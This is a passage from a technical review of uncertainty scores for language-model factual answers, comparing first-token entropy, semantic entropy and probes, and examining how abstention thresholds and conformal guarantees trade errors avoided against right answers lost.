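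That conclusion comes from programming tasks, where a model can write the same function in many ways. A short factual answer, such as a painter's birthplace, can be written in only a few. For such answers, the finding is a reason to repeat the test on larger models, but it is not evidence that entropy fails.

### One token against ten samples

Gabriel and Wang tested whether the first token of one answer could replace repeated sampling. They gave three post-trained models the same 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and told them to answer in as few words as possible. For each greedy answer they computed the first-token score described earlier, φ = 1 − H / log 100, where H is the first-token entropy. φ ranks the answers in the reverse order of H, so its AUROC measures how well first-token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

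They compared φ with scores based on ten more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. One was the share of samples that meant the same as the greedy answer, and another was the share that matched it word for word, ignoring case, articles and punctuation. They also asked each model to state the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | First-token entropy | Agreement in meaning | Agreement in wording | Stated confidence |
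|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.769 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.774 |
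| Mean | | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 |

First-token entropy had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations and was 0.002 below stated confidence in the sixth. It used about one eleventh of the compute for generation, even before counting the comparisons of meaning.

First-token entropy is far from perfect at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On TriviaQA, its average AUROC was 0.764, which means a random wrong answer has lower entropy than a random right one almost a quarter of the time. On PopQA, the average was 0.875, so this happens about one time in eight.

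To test whether the differences were due to chance, Gabriel and Wang drew 1,000 random resamples of the questions and counted how often first-token entropy no longer scored higher than agreement in meaning. Its lead was statistically significant in three of the six combinations: Mistral on PopQA and Qwen on both sets. Two would remain significant under a stricter cut-off that allows for making six comparisons. Gabriel and Wang therefore say that first-token entropy matches agreement in meaning, not that it is always better.

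The comparison also favours entropy because a share of ten samples can take only eleven values, so many answers tie, whereas entropy can separate answers that differ only slightly. More samples would reduce the ties but require more computation. Gabriel and Wang also tried a cruder score, the share of samples whose first word matched that of the greedy answer. It draws on much the same information as first-token entropy but averaged only 0.752, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution that the model has already computed exactly.

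Gabriel and Wang then tested whether sampling adds anything once the first-token entropy is known. The correlation between φ and agreement in meaning ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, with a mean of 0.67. At the mean correlation, the two scores share less than half of their variance, so they are not interchangeable. But combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, and by 0.045 at most, for Mistral on TriviaQA. Most of what agreement in meaning measures beyond φ therefore does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

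Finally, Gabriel and Wang checked whether first-token entropy was only a stand-in for answer length. Longer answers had slightly lower φ, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25, and wrong answers tended to be longer. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation almost disappeared on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04) but remained at about −0.18 on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral, so length still has a small effect there.

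### Why the first token carries most of the signal

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how the entropy signal changes within an invented passage. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which annotators marked the invented passages. They recomputed the token probabilities for four models and tested how well entropy separated invented tokens from sound ones. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of an invented passage, but barely above the chance level of 0.5 for later tokens. The median invented passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy was almost no help in detecting most of its tokens.

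The replies in RAGTruth draw on documents supplied to the model and are often long, so these figures may not hold for short answers from memory. The explanation should still apply, because the first part of a name makes the rest easy to predict, as with the painter's birthplace. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer that mentions Harry Potter. Confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter", which does not fit the question, and near its maximum from "philosopher" onwards, because the rest of the book's title follows from the name.

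Averaging entropy over tokens makes long wrong names look more certain than short ones. Suppose the first token of a name has an entropy of 1.2 nats and each later token has 0.1. The mean is 1.2 nats for a one-token name, 0.65 for two tokens and 0.375 for four. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the system would withhold the first two names and give the third, even though the model was equally unsure which name to write in all three cases.

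Kim and colleagues compared first-token, mean, maximum and minimum entropy as baselines for a new decoding method. Unlike the other tests here, theirs applied a threshold, chosen on training questions, and gave the models a passage to read before answering. In the main test, half the passages were useful and half were irrelevant, and the models already knew the answers to half the questions. The models should therefore have abstained in the quarter of cases where they had neither a useful passage nor the knowledge. In a second test, a search system supplied the passage. The table shows reliability scores from 0 to 100, averaged over four models and three question sets. The score combines accuracy with the share of replies that are either right or abstentions.

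| Score | Main test | Passage from a search system |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 46.1 | 55.5 |
| Mean entropy | 46.2 | 54.7 |
| Minimum entropy | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Never abstaining | 50.0 | 41.6 |

First-token entropy was the best of the four scores in nine of the twelve combinations in the main test. Maximum entropy was slightly better in the other three, all of which used Mistral. In the second test, the first-token, maximum and mean scores performed almost equally.

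The large gap in the main test is partly due to poorly fitting thresholds. Mean and maximum entropy did worse than never abstaining, which can happen only if the system withholds many right answers. On TriviaQA, the maximum-entropy rule cut Llama 3's accuracy from 50% to 16%. A threshold that suited the training questions was evidently much too strict for the test questions. The results therefore support first-token entropy as the safer default, but they do not show that it ranks answers much better than maximum entropy. Minimum entropy is a poor choice in both tests, since almost any answer contains at least one token that is easy to predict.

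### When semantic entropy repays its cost

Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so it doesn't require choosing a token. Kuhn and colleagues tested it on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 8,000 TriviaQA questions without the documents. With ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 for the largest model. It clearly outperformed predictive entropy, and its lead grew with model size.

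Semantic entropy worked because the model's ten sampled answers had more distinct meanings when it was wrong (3.89 on average) than when it was right (1.89). Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, whose questions are about a passage the model can read, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and the count reached 0.66.

Sampling temperature also affects AUROC. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest score at 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced too many poor answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at 1.0, so their results probably understate how well predictive entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones.

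Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*). They intend it only to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the error is not arbitrary in this sense, and the semantic entropy is zero.

Generating the extra answers takes the most computation. Ten answers also form 45 pairs, and the smaller model that compares their meanings may have to judge each pair in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues consider this added computation small because the comparison model has only 1.5 billion parameters and each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each existing group.

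More recent evidence suggests that the extra answers often add little. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty scores on five post-trained models, including GPT-4.1. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when the most uncertain answers are removed first, up to 75% of them. A score of 0 is no better than random removal, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On 539 questions with a single right answer, mean token entropy, which needs only one answer from the model, scored 0.593, compared with 0.589 for semantic entropy and 0.587 for predictive entropy.

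The difference from Kuhn and colleagues' results may come from the models. A base model continues text in many styles, so grouping its answers by meaning removes a lot of irrelevant variation. A post-trained model that answers briefly has much less of this variation to remove. The two studies also used different questions and grading methods, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

Sampling did help when it was used to calculate semantic density, which measures how closely the sampled answers cluster in meaning around the answer given. Semantic density had the highest ratio in *Why Don't You Know?*, at 0.644. Stated confidence came second at 0.611, though it did poorly in Gabriel and Wang's tests. Model size explains much of the difference. Stated confidence had a ratio of 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Gabriel and Wang used, and 0.855 for GPT-4.1. Its low AUROC in small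 models therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works in larger ones.

Repeated sampling is also useful when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per prompt from two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models and computed the entropy of those answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Semantic entropy did no better, but the researchers grouped answers by exact match after standardising their format, so the comparison is weak evidence about grouping by meaning. The tasks were arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions, so the figures may not apply to facts recalled from memory.

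These studies give little reason to use semantic entropy for short answers from a post-trained model whose probabilities are accessible. Its extra computation is easier to justify for base models and for answers in full sentences, where wording varies more. If the probabilities are hidden, repeated sampling is the only way to estimate entropy.

### Questions with several answers or several readings

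*Why Don't You Know?* measures how much multiple right answers and ambiguity distort uncertainty scores, using three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what it means. Human annotators checked every version. A response to the third version counts as wrong unless it requests clarification.

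The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for five of the scores, averaged over the five models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
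| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 scores did worse on questions with several right answers, as one would expect from the example of Google's founders. Semantic entropy kept only a small lead over mean token entropy on these questions. With Qwen-2.5-14B, however, seven of the 16 scores did slightly better on them.

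When questions were ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered with lower uncertainty than on the questions they got wrong, so a threshold that catches ordinary errors would let many of these answers through.

Ambiguity still affects entropy. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measured how much models' uncertainty fell after questions were clarified. When ambiguity was the source of the uncertainty, it fell by 28% to 67%, depending on the model and the question set. It fell by less when the model lacked the knowledge. An ambiguous question thus has higher entropy than a clear version of the same question, but often lower entropy than a question the model cannot answer.

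One remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding ambiguity information to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset it tested. The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels, which many operators will not have.

### How answer length and grading can distort the results

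An AUROC also depends on the grades, and random grading mistakes move it towards 0.5. Suppose half the answers are right, the true AUROC is 0.80, and the grader mislabels one answer in ten regardless of its entropy. The measured AUROC would be about 0.74. Entropy would look less useful than it is, but a comparison between two AUROCs would still be fair.

Grading mistakes that depend on the reply's length are worse. Many studies grade with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares, in order, with the reference answer. Its usual form penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only one of the reply's six words matches. ROUGE-L comes to 0.29, so a study that requires more than 0.3 would mark this right answer wrong. Summed entropy also tends to be higher for long replies, so it would count as having detected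 an error that the model never made.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is biased whenever the grader's mistakes correlate with the uncertainty score. They also tested eight uncertainty scores with seven grading methods, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the grading method changed which uncertainty score performed best.

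The clearest evidence came from a deliberately naive score, the length of the answer. It competed well with real uncertainty scores when the grader compared words, but came last when another language model did the grading. To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. Grading by a language model agreed best with the human grades and depended least on length. They recommend this method, provided researchers first check it against human grades for their task.

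Kuhn and colleagues graded answers using ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off, and they computed semantic entropy from sequence probabilities, which shrink as answers get longer. They got similar results with other grading rules, but those also compared words. The bias is probably smaller on TriviaQA, where reference answers are short and adjusting for length made no difference to predictive entropy. Still, their AUROC of 0.83 is not directly comparable with the figures from Gabriel and Wang, who used a language model for grading.

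That grader, Qwen2.5-14B, may itself be biased because it belongs to the same family as one of the three models it graded. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge this and did not check its grades against human ones. Two of first-token entropy's three significant leads over agreement in meaning were on Qwen's answers. On the other two models' answers, first-token entropy was still ahead in all four combinations, but significantly so in only one.

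## Trials of threshold rules: errors avoided and answers lost

An operator who uses any of these scores has to choose one threshold and lose the answers it withholds. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 correctly and 400 incorrectly, and the operator tries three entropy thresholds. The loosest lets through 700 answers, 180 of them wrong. The middle one lets through 400, with 60 wrong, and the tightest lets through 280, with 40 wrong. The table gives each threshold's total score at three values of *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer.

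| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers lost | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 2 | Score at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40.0% | 0 | 200 | −200 | −3,000 |
| Loose | 70% | 25.7% | 80 | 340 | 160 | −1,100 |
| Tighter | 40% | 15.0% | 260 | 280 | 220 | −200 |
| Tightest | 28% | 14.3% | 360 | 200 | 160 | −120 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loose threshold scores best when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and the tighter one scores best when it is 2. At a penalty of 9 points, every threshold scores below zero, so the operator does best by declining every question. Moving from the loose threshold to the tighter one removes 120 errors and 180 right answers, which raises the score only if the penalty is more than 1.5 points. Tightening the threshold again removes another 20 errors and 100 right answers, which raises the score only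 if the penalty is more than 5 points.

Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, stays above 14% because the 40 remaining errors and the 240 remaining correct answers all have entropies close to zero. Lowering the threshold further would remove right and wrong answers in about the same proportion, so an operator who needs an error rate of 5% cannot get it from this score while still answering a useful share of questions.

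Even with a perfect score, a system must decline some questions, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum share. The overall error rate μ is a weighted average of the error rates on answered and declined questions, and the rate on declined questions cannot exceed 100%. If the system answers a share *p* of the questions with an error rate of at most α, then μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), so it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. With μ at 40% and α at 15%, the minimum is 29%. With a perfect score, the system could answer about 706 questions at a 15% error rate, including all 600 it gets right. With the tighter threshold, it answers only 400 at the same error rate, about 300 fewer, because the ranking is imperfect.

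### Thresholds from twenty graded questions

An early large trial, reported in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), used top probability in place of entropy. It tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using almost 600,000 prompts. Newer models have since replaced all 14, so the patterns in the results matter more than the exact figures. The models replied with a letter, and the researchers recorded its probability. With four options, this probability closely tracks entropy. If the chosen letter has a probability of 0.8, the other three share 0.2, so the entropy must be between 0.50 and 0.72 nats.

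Most of the 14 models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. An operator therefore could not set a threshold from the probabilities alone.

Ranking, however, improved with accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Falcon 7B had an accuracy of 29% and an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 87% and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite trend on programming tasks, which can have many correct answers, unlike multiple-choice questions.

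To turn the ranking into a rule, Plaut and colleagues drew 20 questions with known answers, chose the threshold for each model that scored best on them, and applied it to the remaining questions. The table gives scores per 100 questions for six of the models.

| Model | c = 1, answering everything | c = 1, with threshold | Declined | c = 2, answering everything | c = 2, with threshold | Declined |
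|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | 82% | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | 15% | −29.4 | −1.5 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | 31% | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 31% | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 10% | 60.0 | 65.2 | 10% |

With a penalty of 1, the thresholds added little to the scores of models that were usually right, and Llama 3 70B declined nothing. The gains were larger with a penalty of 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points by declining 61% of the questions. Falcon gained 110 points but still scored −2.7, and Mistral scored −1.5. Both would have done better by declining every question, which scores 0.

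Twenty questions were enough, on average, to set the thresholds. Using half of all the questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score at a penalty of 2 only to 27.6. With ten questions, Mistral's score fell to −6.4 and GPT-4 Turbo's did not improve.

The thresholds did less well on single question sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral declined 40% of the questions, and its score at a penalty of 1 fell from 41.9 to 35.2. On TruthfulQA at a penalty of 2, Yi 34B declined only 5% and scored −34.3. Such misses are to be expected when a threshold is set from so few questions. Mistral was right 71% of the time on ARC-Challenge, so a sample of 20 would contain about six errors from which to estimate where errors begin to outweigh right answers.

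### A rule that needs no graded questions

An operator without an answer key can set the threshold from the entropies alone. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) evaluated a rule under which a model abstains when its token entropy is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the question set. They chose this threshold over three others: the mean, the mean plus half a standard deviation, and the mean plus two. They tested four post-trained models with two to eight billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets.

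Without a threshold, the models got an average of 40.3 questions in 100 wrong. The entropy rule withheld 8.3 of those wrong answers and 4.6 right ones, so selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, fell only from 40% to 37%.

The rule is weak because the mean and standard deviation don't measure how many answers are wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B got 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the rule withheld 20 answers, 12 of them wrong. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, the same model got 68 wrong, but the rule withheld only three answers. When a model is uncertain about most questions in a set, the mean entropy is high, so few answers are far above it.

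Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal proposed the entropy rule only as a baseline for their own method, which asks each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" among the options. If the model's choice changes, the system abstains. The method requires a second call to the model, and it withheld 20.1 errors and 9.3 right answers per 100 questions. The models rarely chose the new option. Of 39 questions that Qwen3-4B first got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, it changed its answer to "I don't know" on two and to another option on 21.

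The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on the question sets. The entropy rule then withheld 7.4 errors and 6.8 right answers per 100 questions, almost one right answer lost for every error avoided. They explain that fine-tuning raises the models' confidence and makes entropy less informative. For the fine-tuned Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the rule withheld 10 errors and 14 right answers. Each result comes from only 100 questions, but the average across eight combinations of model and question set also shows the rule withholding many right answers.

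### Tuning the threshold to a target error rate

Many operators will have a tolerable error rate in mind but no penalty for wrong answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether a threshold tuned to a target error rate achieves that rate on new questions. They used four models with three to eight billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions rewritten as open ones). For each model and set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 to set the threshold and 150 to test it.

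The tuning rule picks the highest threshold at which the error rate among the answered calibration questions stays at or below the target. Phillips and colleagues applied it to targets from 5% to 30% and calculated the target calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between the target and the error rate on the test questions. For example, if a threshold tuned to 10% produced 16% errors and one tuned to 20% produced 18%, the gaps would be 6 and 2 points, giving a target calibration error of 0.04.

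The trial used three scores based on the model's uncertainty, none of which is token entropy itself. The first is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as sequence confidence does. The second is semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers. The third comes from a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy will be high, which avoids the sampling.

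They compared these scores with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the 700 graded questions to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Its input is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They also combined each uncertainty score with the probe. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | Sequence confidence | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy with probe |
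|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The best single score depended on the model. Semantic entropy performed better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, worse for Qwen, and equally well for Gemma. Sequence confidence was no better than chance for Gemma. The rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe was between 0.34 and 0.54, so the two scores contain partly different information.

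Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because all the sampled answers meant the same thing. No threshold on semantic entropy can separate these answers. A probe can help here, because it gave them different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

Low-entropy errors also limit how far the error rate can fall, a limit Phillips and colleagues call a risk floor. Their example is Ministral on BioASQ, where the model was right half the time. With entropy-based scores alone, the error rate fell to 15% only when the model answered very few questions. When the researchers tuned a threshold to a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. The invented example has a similar floor at 14%.

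Adding the probe lowered Ministral's floor. Target calibration error fell from 0.187 to 0.070 with sequence confidence and from 0.071 to 0.061 with semantic entropy. With semantic entropy, AUROC also fell, from 0.811 to 0.791, so someone choosing by AUROC would have picked semantic entropy without the probe, which followed its targets less closely.

Averages over all four models give a more mixed picture of the probe's value.

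| Questions | Score | AUROC alone | AUROC with probe | Target calibration error alone | Target calibration error with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sequence confidence | 0.646 | 0.806 | 0.189 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | Sequence confidence | 0.662 | 0.726 | 0.278 | 0.158 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.109 | 0.156 |
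| MedicalQA | Sequence confidence | 0.622 | 0.662 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.494 |

Adding the probe improved sequence confidence on every dataset. On TriviaQA, the combination came close to semantic entropy without sampling extra answers. Semantic entropy gained from the probe only on TriviaQA. The drop in target calibration error there came mostly from Gemma, whose error fell from 0.215 to 0.057, while the error for Llama and Qwen rose slightly.

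Phillips and colleagues find that the probe helps overall, but acknowledge semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. The models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate. The BioASQ averages are a second exception, mainly because Qwen's target calibration error nearly doubled, from 0.197 to 0.389.

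The high values on MedicalQA need careful interpretation because the researchers substitute the model's overall error rate if no question passes at any target. Gemma got 83% of MedicalQA wrong and had the same target calibration error, 0.657, with the probe alone and with all three combinations. That is about the gap between 83% and the average target of 17.5%, which is consistent with the system declining every question. Such a system would be useless to an operator but not dangerous, since it would give no wrong answers.

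The test sets are also small. At 30% coverage, 150 questions yield 45 answers. If the true error rate is 10%, chance alone will typically shift the observed rate by four or five points. Values of 0.03 to 0.05 are therefore about as low as this test can show, and differences between them mean little.

Phillips and colleagues list further limits. They tested only short answers and small models, and larger models may fail differently. The probe needs graded questions for training. They also trained the combined score on the same questions as the probe, and the probe predicts better on those questions than on new ones.

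### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold tuned to the observed error rate doesn't account for the possibility that the calibration sample had unusually few errors by chance. Statistical methods can account for this, but their guarantees cover different things.

In *TECP*, Xu and Lu (2025) apply conformal prediction to the summed token entropy of sampled answers. This method builds sets of answers that contain a right one with a chosen probability. Xu and Lu collect the entropies of right answers to the calibration questions and set the threshold near the high end. With 99 entropies and a tolerated risk of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest. If a new question comes from the same source, the entropy of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with those 99, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

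The system then keeps every sampled answer that passes, so the guarantee applies to the set of answers rather than to any single one. For all six models on both TriviaQA and CoQA, the sets contained about nine of the ten sampled answers at 10% risk and about eight at 20% risk. Discarding a tenth or a fifth of the answers at random would give sets of the same size, so the sizes are not evidence that entropy removed wrong answers in particular.

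Before they calibrate or test, Xu and Lu also remove every question for which none of the sampled answers is right. The removed questions are the ones a system should decline, and an operator cannot filter them out of new questions.

For a system that gives one answer or none, a limit on selective risk is the more useful guarantee. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides one that works with any uncertainty score. The operator first chooses a maximum selective risk, say 20%, and a confidence level, say 95%, then grades the model's answers to a set of calibration questions, such as the 1,000 in the invented example.

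At the tighter threshold, 60 of 400 answers (15%) were wrong, but the true error rate could be higher if the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true rate at which 60 or fewer errors in 400 answers would occur at least 5% of the time. Here it is 18.3%, so the threshold passes. The tightest threshold also passes, with a bound of 18.2%, but the loose one fails, with a bound of 28.6%. The system adopts the tighter threshold because it allows the most answers of those that pass.

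The 95% confidence level applies to a threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most generous one that passes would make it more likely that one passes by chance. Wang, Duan and colleagues therefore accept a threshold only if every lower one has also passed. The lowest thresholds let through too few answers to pass, since even with no errors it takes 14 answers to bring the bound below 20%, so in practice the sequence has to start at a threshold that lets through enough answers.

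If the calibration questions and new questions come from the same source, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds 20%. This guarantee does not apply to individual answers or subjects, and it does not limit how many right answers the system withholds.

With a target error rate of 15%, the allowance for luck would force the system to decline every question. The tighter threshold meets the target exactly in the sample and the tightest one beats it slightly, but the upper bounds for both are above 18%. At an observed error rate of 14.3%, getting the bound below 15% would take nearly 7,000 answered questions, which means grading about 24,000 calibration questions.

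Wang, Duan and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. The average error rate on the test questions stayed below each target. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this held even when a tenth of the questions were used for calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the same model kept 85% of its right answers at a target error rate of 15% and all of them at 19%.

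Other methods try to give up less coverage by limiting the error rate only on average over many calibration samples. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found an error in one such method, LEC, which some of them had helped develop. LEC picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the number of errors at least one below the target share. With 400 answers and a target of 20%, that allows 79 errors. They constructed a case with 25 calibration questions in which LEC's error rate is 20.8%, above the guaranteed 20%.

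Their repaired method first uses separate questions to certify a safe threshold, then relaxes it by a limited number of steps. The table compares the two methods on TriviaQA at a target of 20%, using a score that ranks answers in the same order as sequence confidence.

| Model | Coverage, LEC | Selective risk, LEC | Coverage, repaired method | Selective risk, repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
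| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

LEC's error rates were very close to the target despite the gap in its proof. The repaired method made about half the errors the target allowed but left many more questions unanswered. With Qwen2.5-7B, it answered only four questions in 1,000. On CommonsenseQA, it answered 61% to 78% of the questions.

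AUROCs were similar on the two sets, so ranking does not explain the difference. The method needs a safety margin, which is the starting threshold's coverage multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and the threshold's error rate. At a target of 20%, a threshold that answers 60% of questions with 6% errors has a margin of 0.6 × 0.14, or 0.084. One that answers 10% with 10% errors has a margin of 0.01, which chance variation in the calibration sample can easily eliminate. For Qwen2.5-32B, the typical margin was 0.082 on CommonsenseQA and 0.017 on TriviaQA.

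The very low coverage is partly due to this particular method. Wang, Ye and colleagues also tried learn-then-test, which COIN builds on, and the model answered more questions with it in 51 of 60 comparisons. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a simpler calibration rule, but its guarantee holds in the limit as the calibration set grows, so an operator with a few hundred graded questions gets no firm assurance from it.

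### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. The tests meet this assumption by splitting one question set at random, but an operator who calibrates on quiz questions and then opens the system to the public cannot be sure that it holds.

In the invented example, the tighter threshold lets through 57% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. Suppose both shares stay the same on more obscure questions, but the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 24%, the average that Gabriel and Wang measured on PopQA. Out of 1,000 such questions, the system would answer 136 rightly and 114 wrongly. Selective risk would be 46%, although the operator had a guarantee of at most 20%. The risk would be higher because the model produces many more wrong answers. The AUROC could still be the same, because entropy separates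 right answers from wrong ones equally well.

Real entropies would also shift. The damage will be smaller if the model is less certain about obscure questions, because the threshold will then stop more of its wrong answers, and greater if the model is confidently wrong about them.

Bai and Jin (2026) report in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that their method for limiting risk among accepted predictions extends to shifts in the data distribution. Correcting for any such shift requires some information about how the new questions differ from the old ones, which an operator may not have when a new kind of user arrives.

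The trials also give some evidence that a threshold chosen for one subject may not work as well on another. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, the models were about equally accurate on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, and WinoGrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to. However, the average AUROC was 0.68 on HellaSwag and 0.58 on WinoGrande. A threshold that works on HellaSwag would therefore filter out far fewer errors on WinoGrande, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two sets would not reveal this.

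Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 to abstain on one question set and tested it on another, supplying a passage each time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the model's reliability score was 68.8 after training on that set and about 60 after training on either of the others. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions made almost no difference. A rule learned on one question set evidently transfers to some sets but not others, so an operator has to test it in each case.

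Changing the model is a greater risk, because further post-training lowers entropy, so the model answers too many questions under the old threshold. The score may also stop working on the new model, as sequence confidence did for Gemma in the tests by Phillips and colleagues. Changing the language can shift the scores too, because the same name may split into more tokens, which changes summed and mean entropy even if the model is equally accurate in both languages.

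A small check can detect the largest failures. A random sample of 20 of the system's answers to the new questions should contain about four errors if the true selective risk is 20%, and about nine if it is 46%, as in the example. If the true risk were 20%, only about one sample in a hundred would contain nine or more errors.

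## Controlled comparisons: why some wrong answers have low entropy

Low-entropy errors cause the risk floor that Phillips and colleagues found. To find the source of these errors, researchers keep the questions fixed and change either the model's training or the prompt. Comparisons of training stages show that post-training makes the errors much more common. Some of the errors concern facts that the same model states correctly when prompted differently.

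### Confident errors before and after post-training

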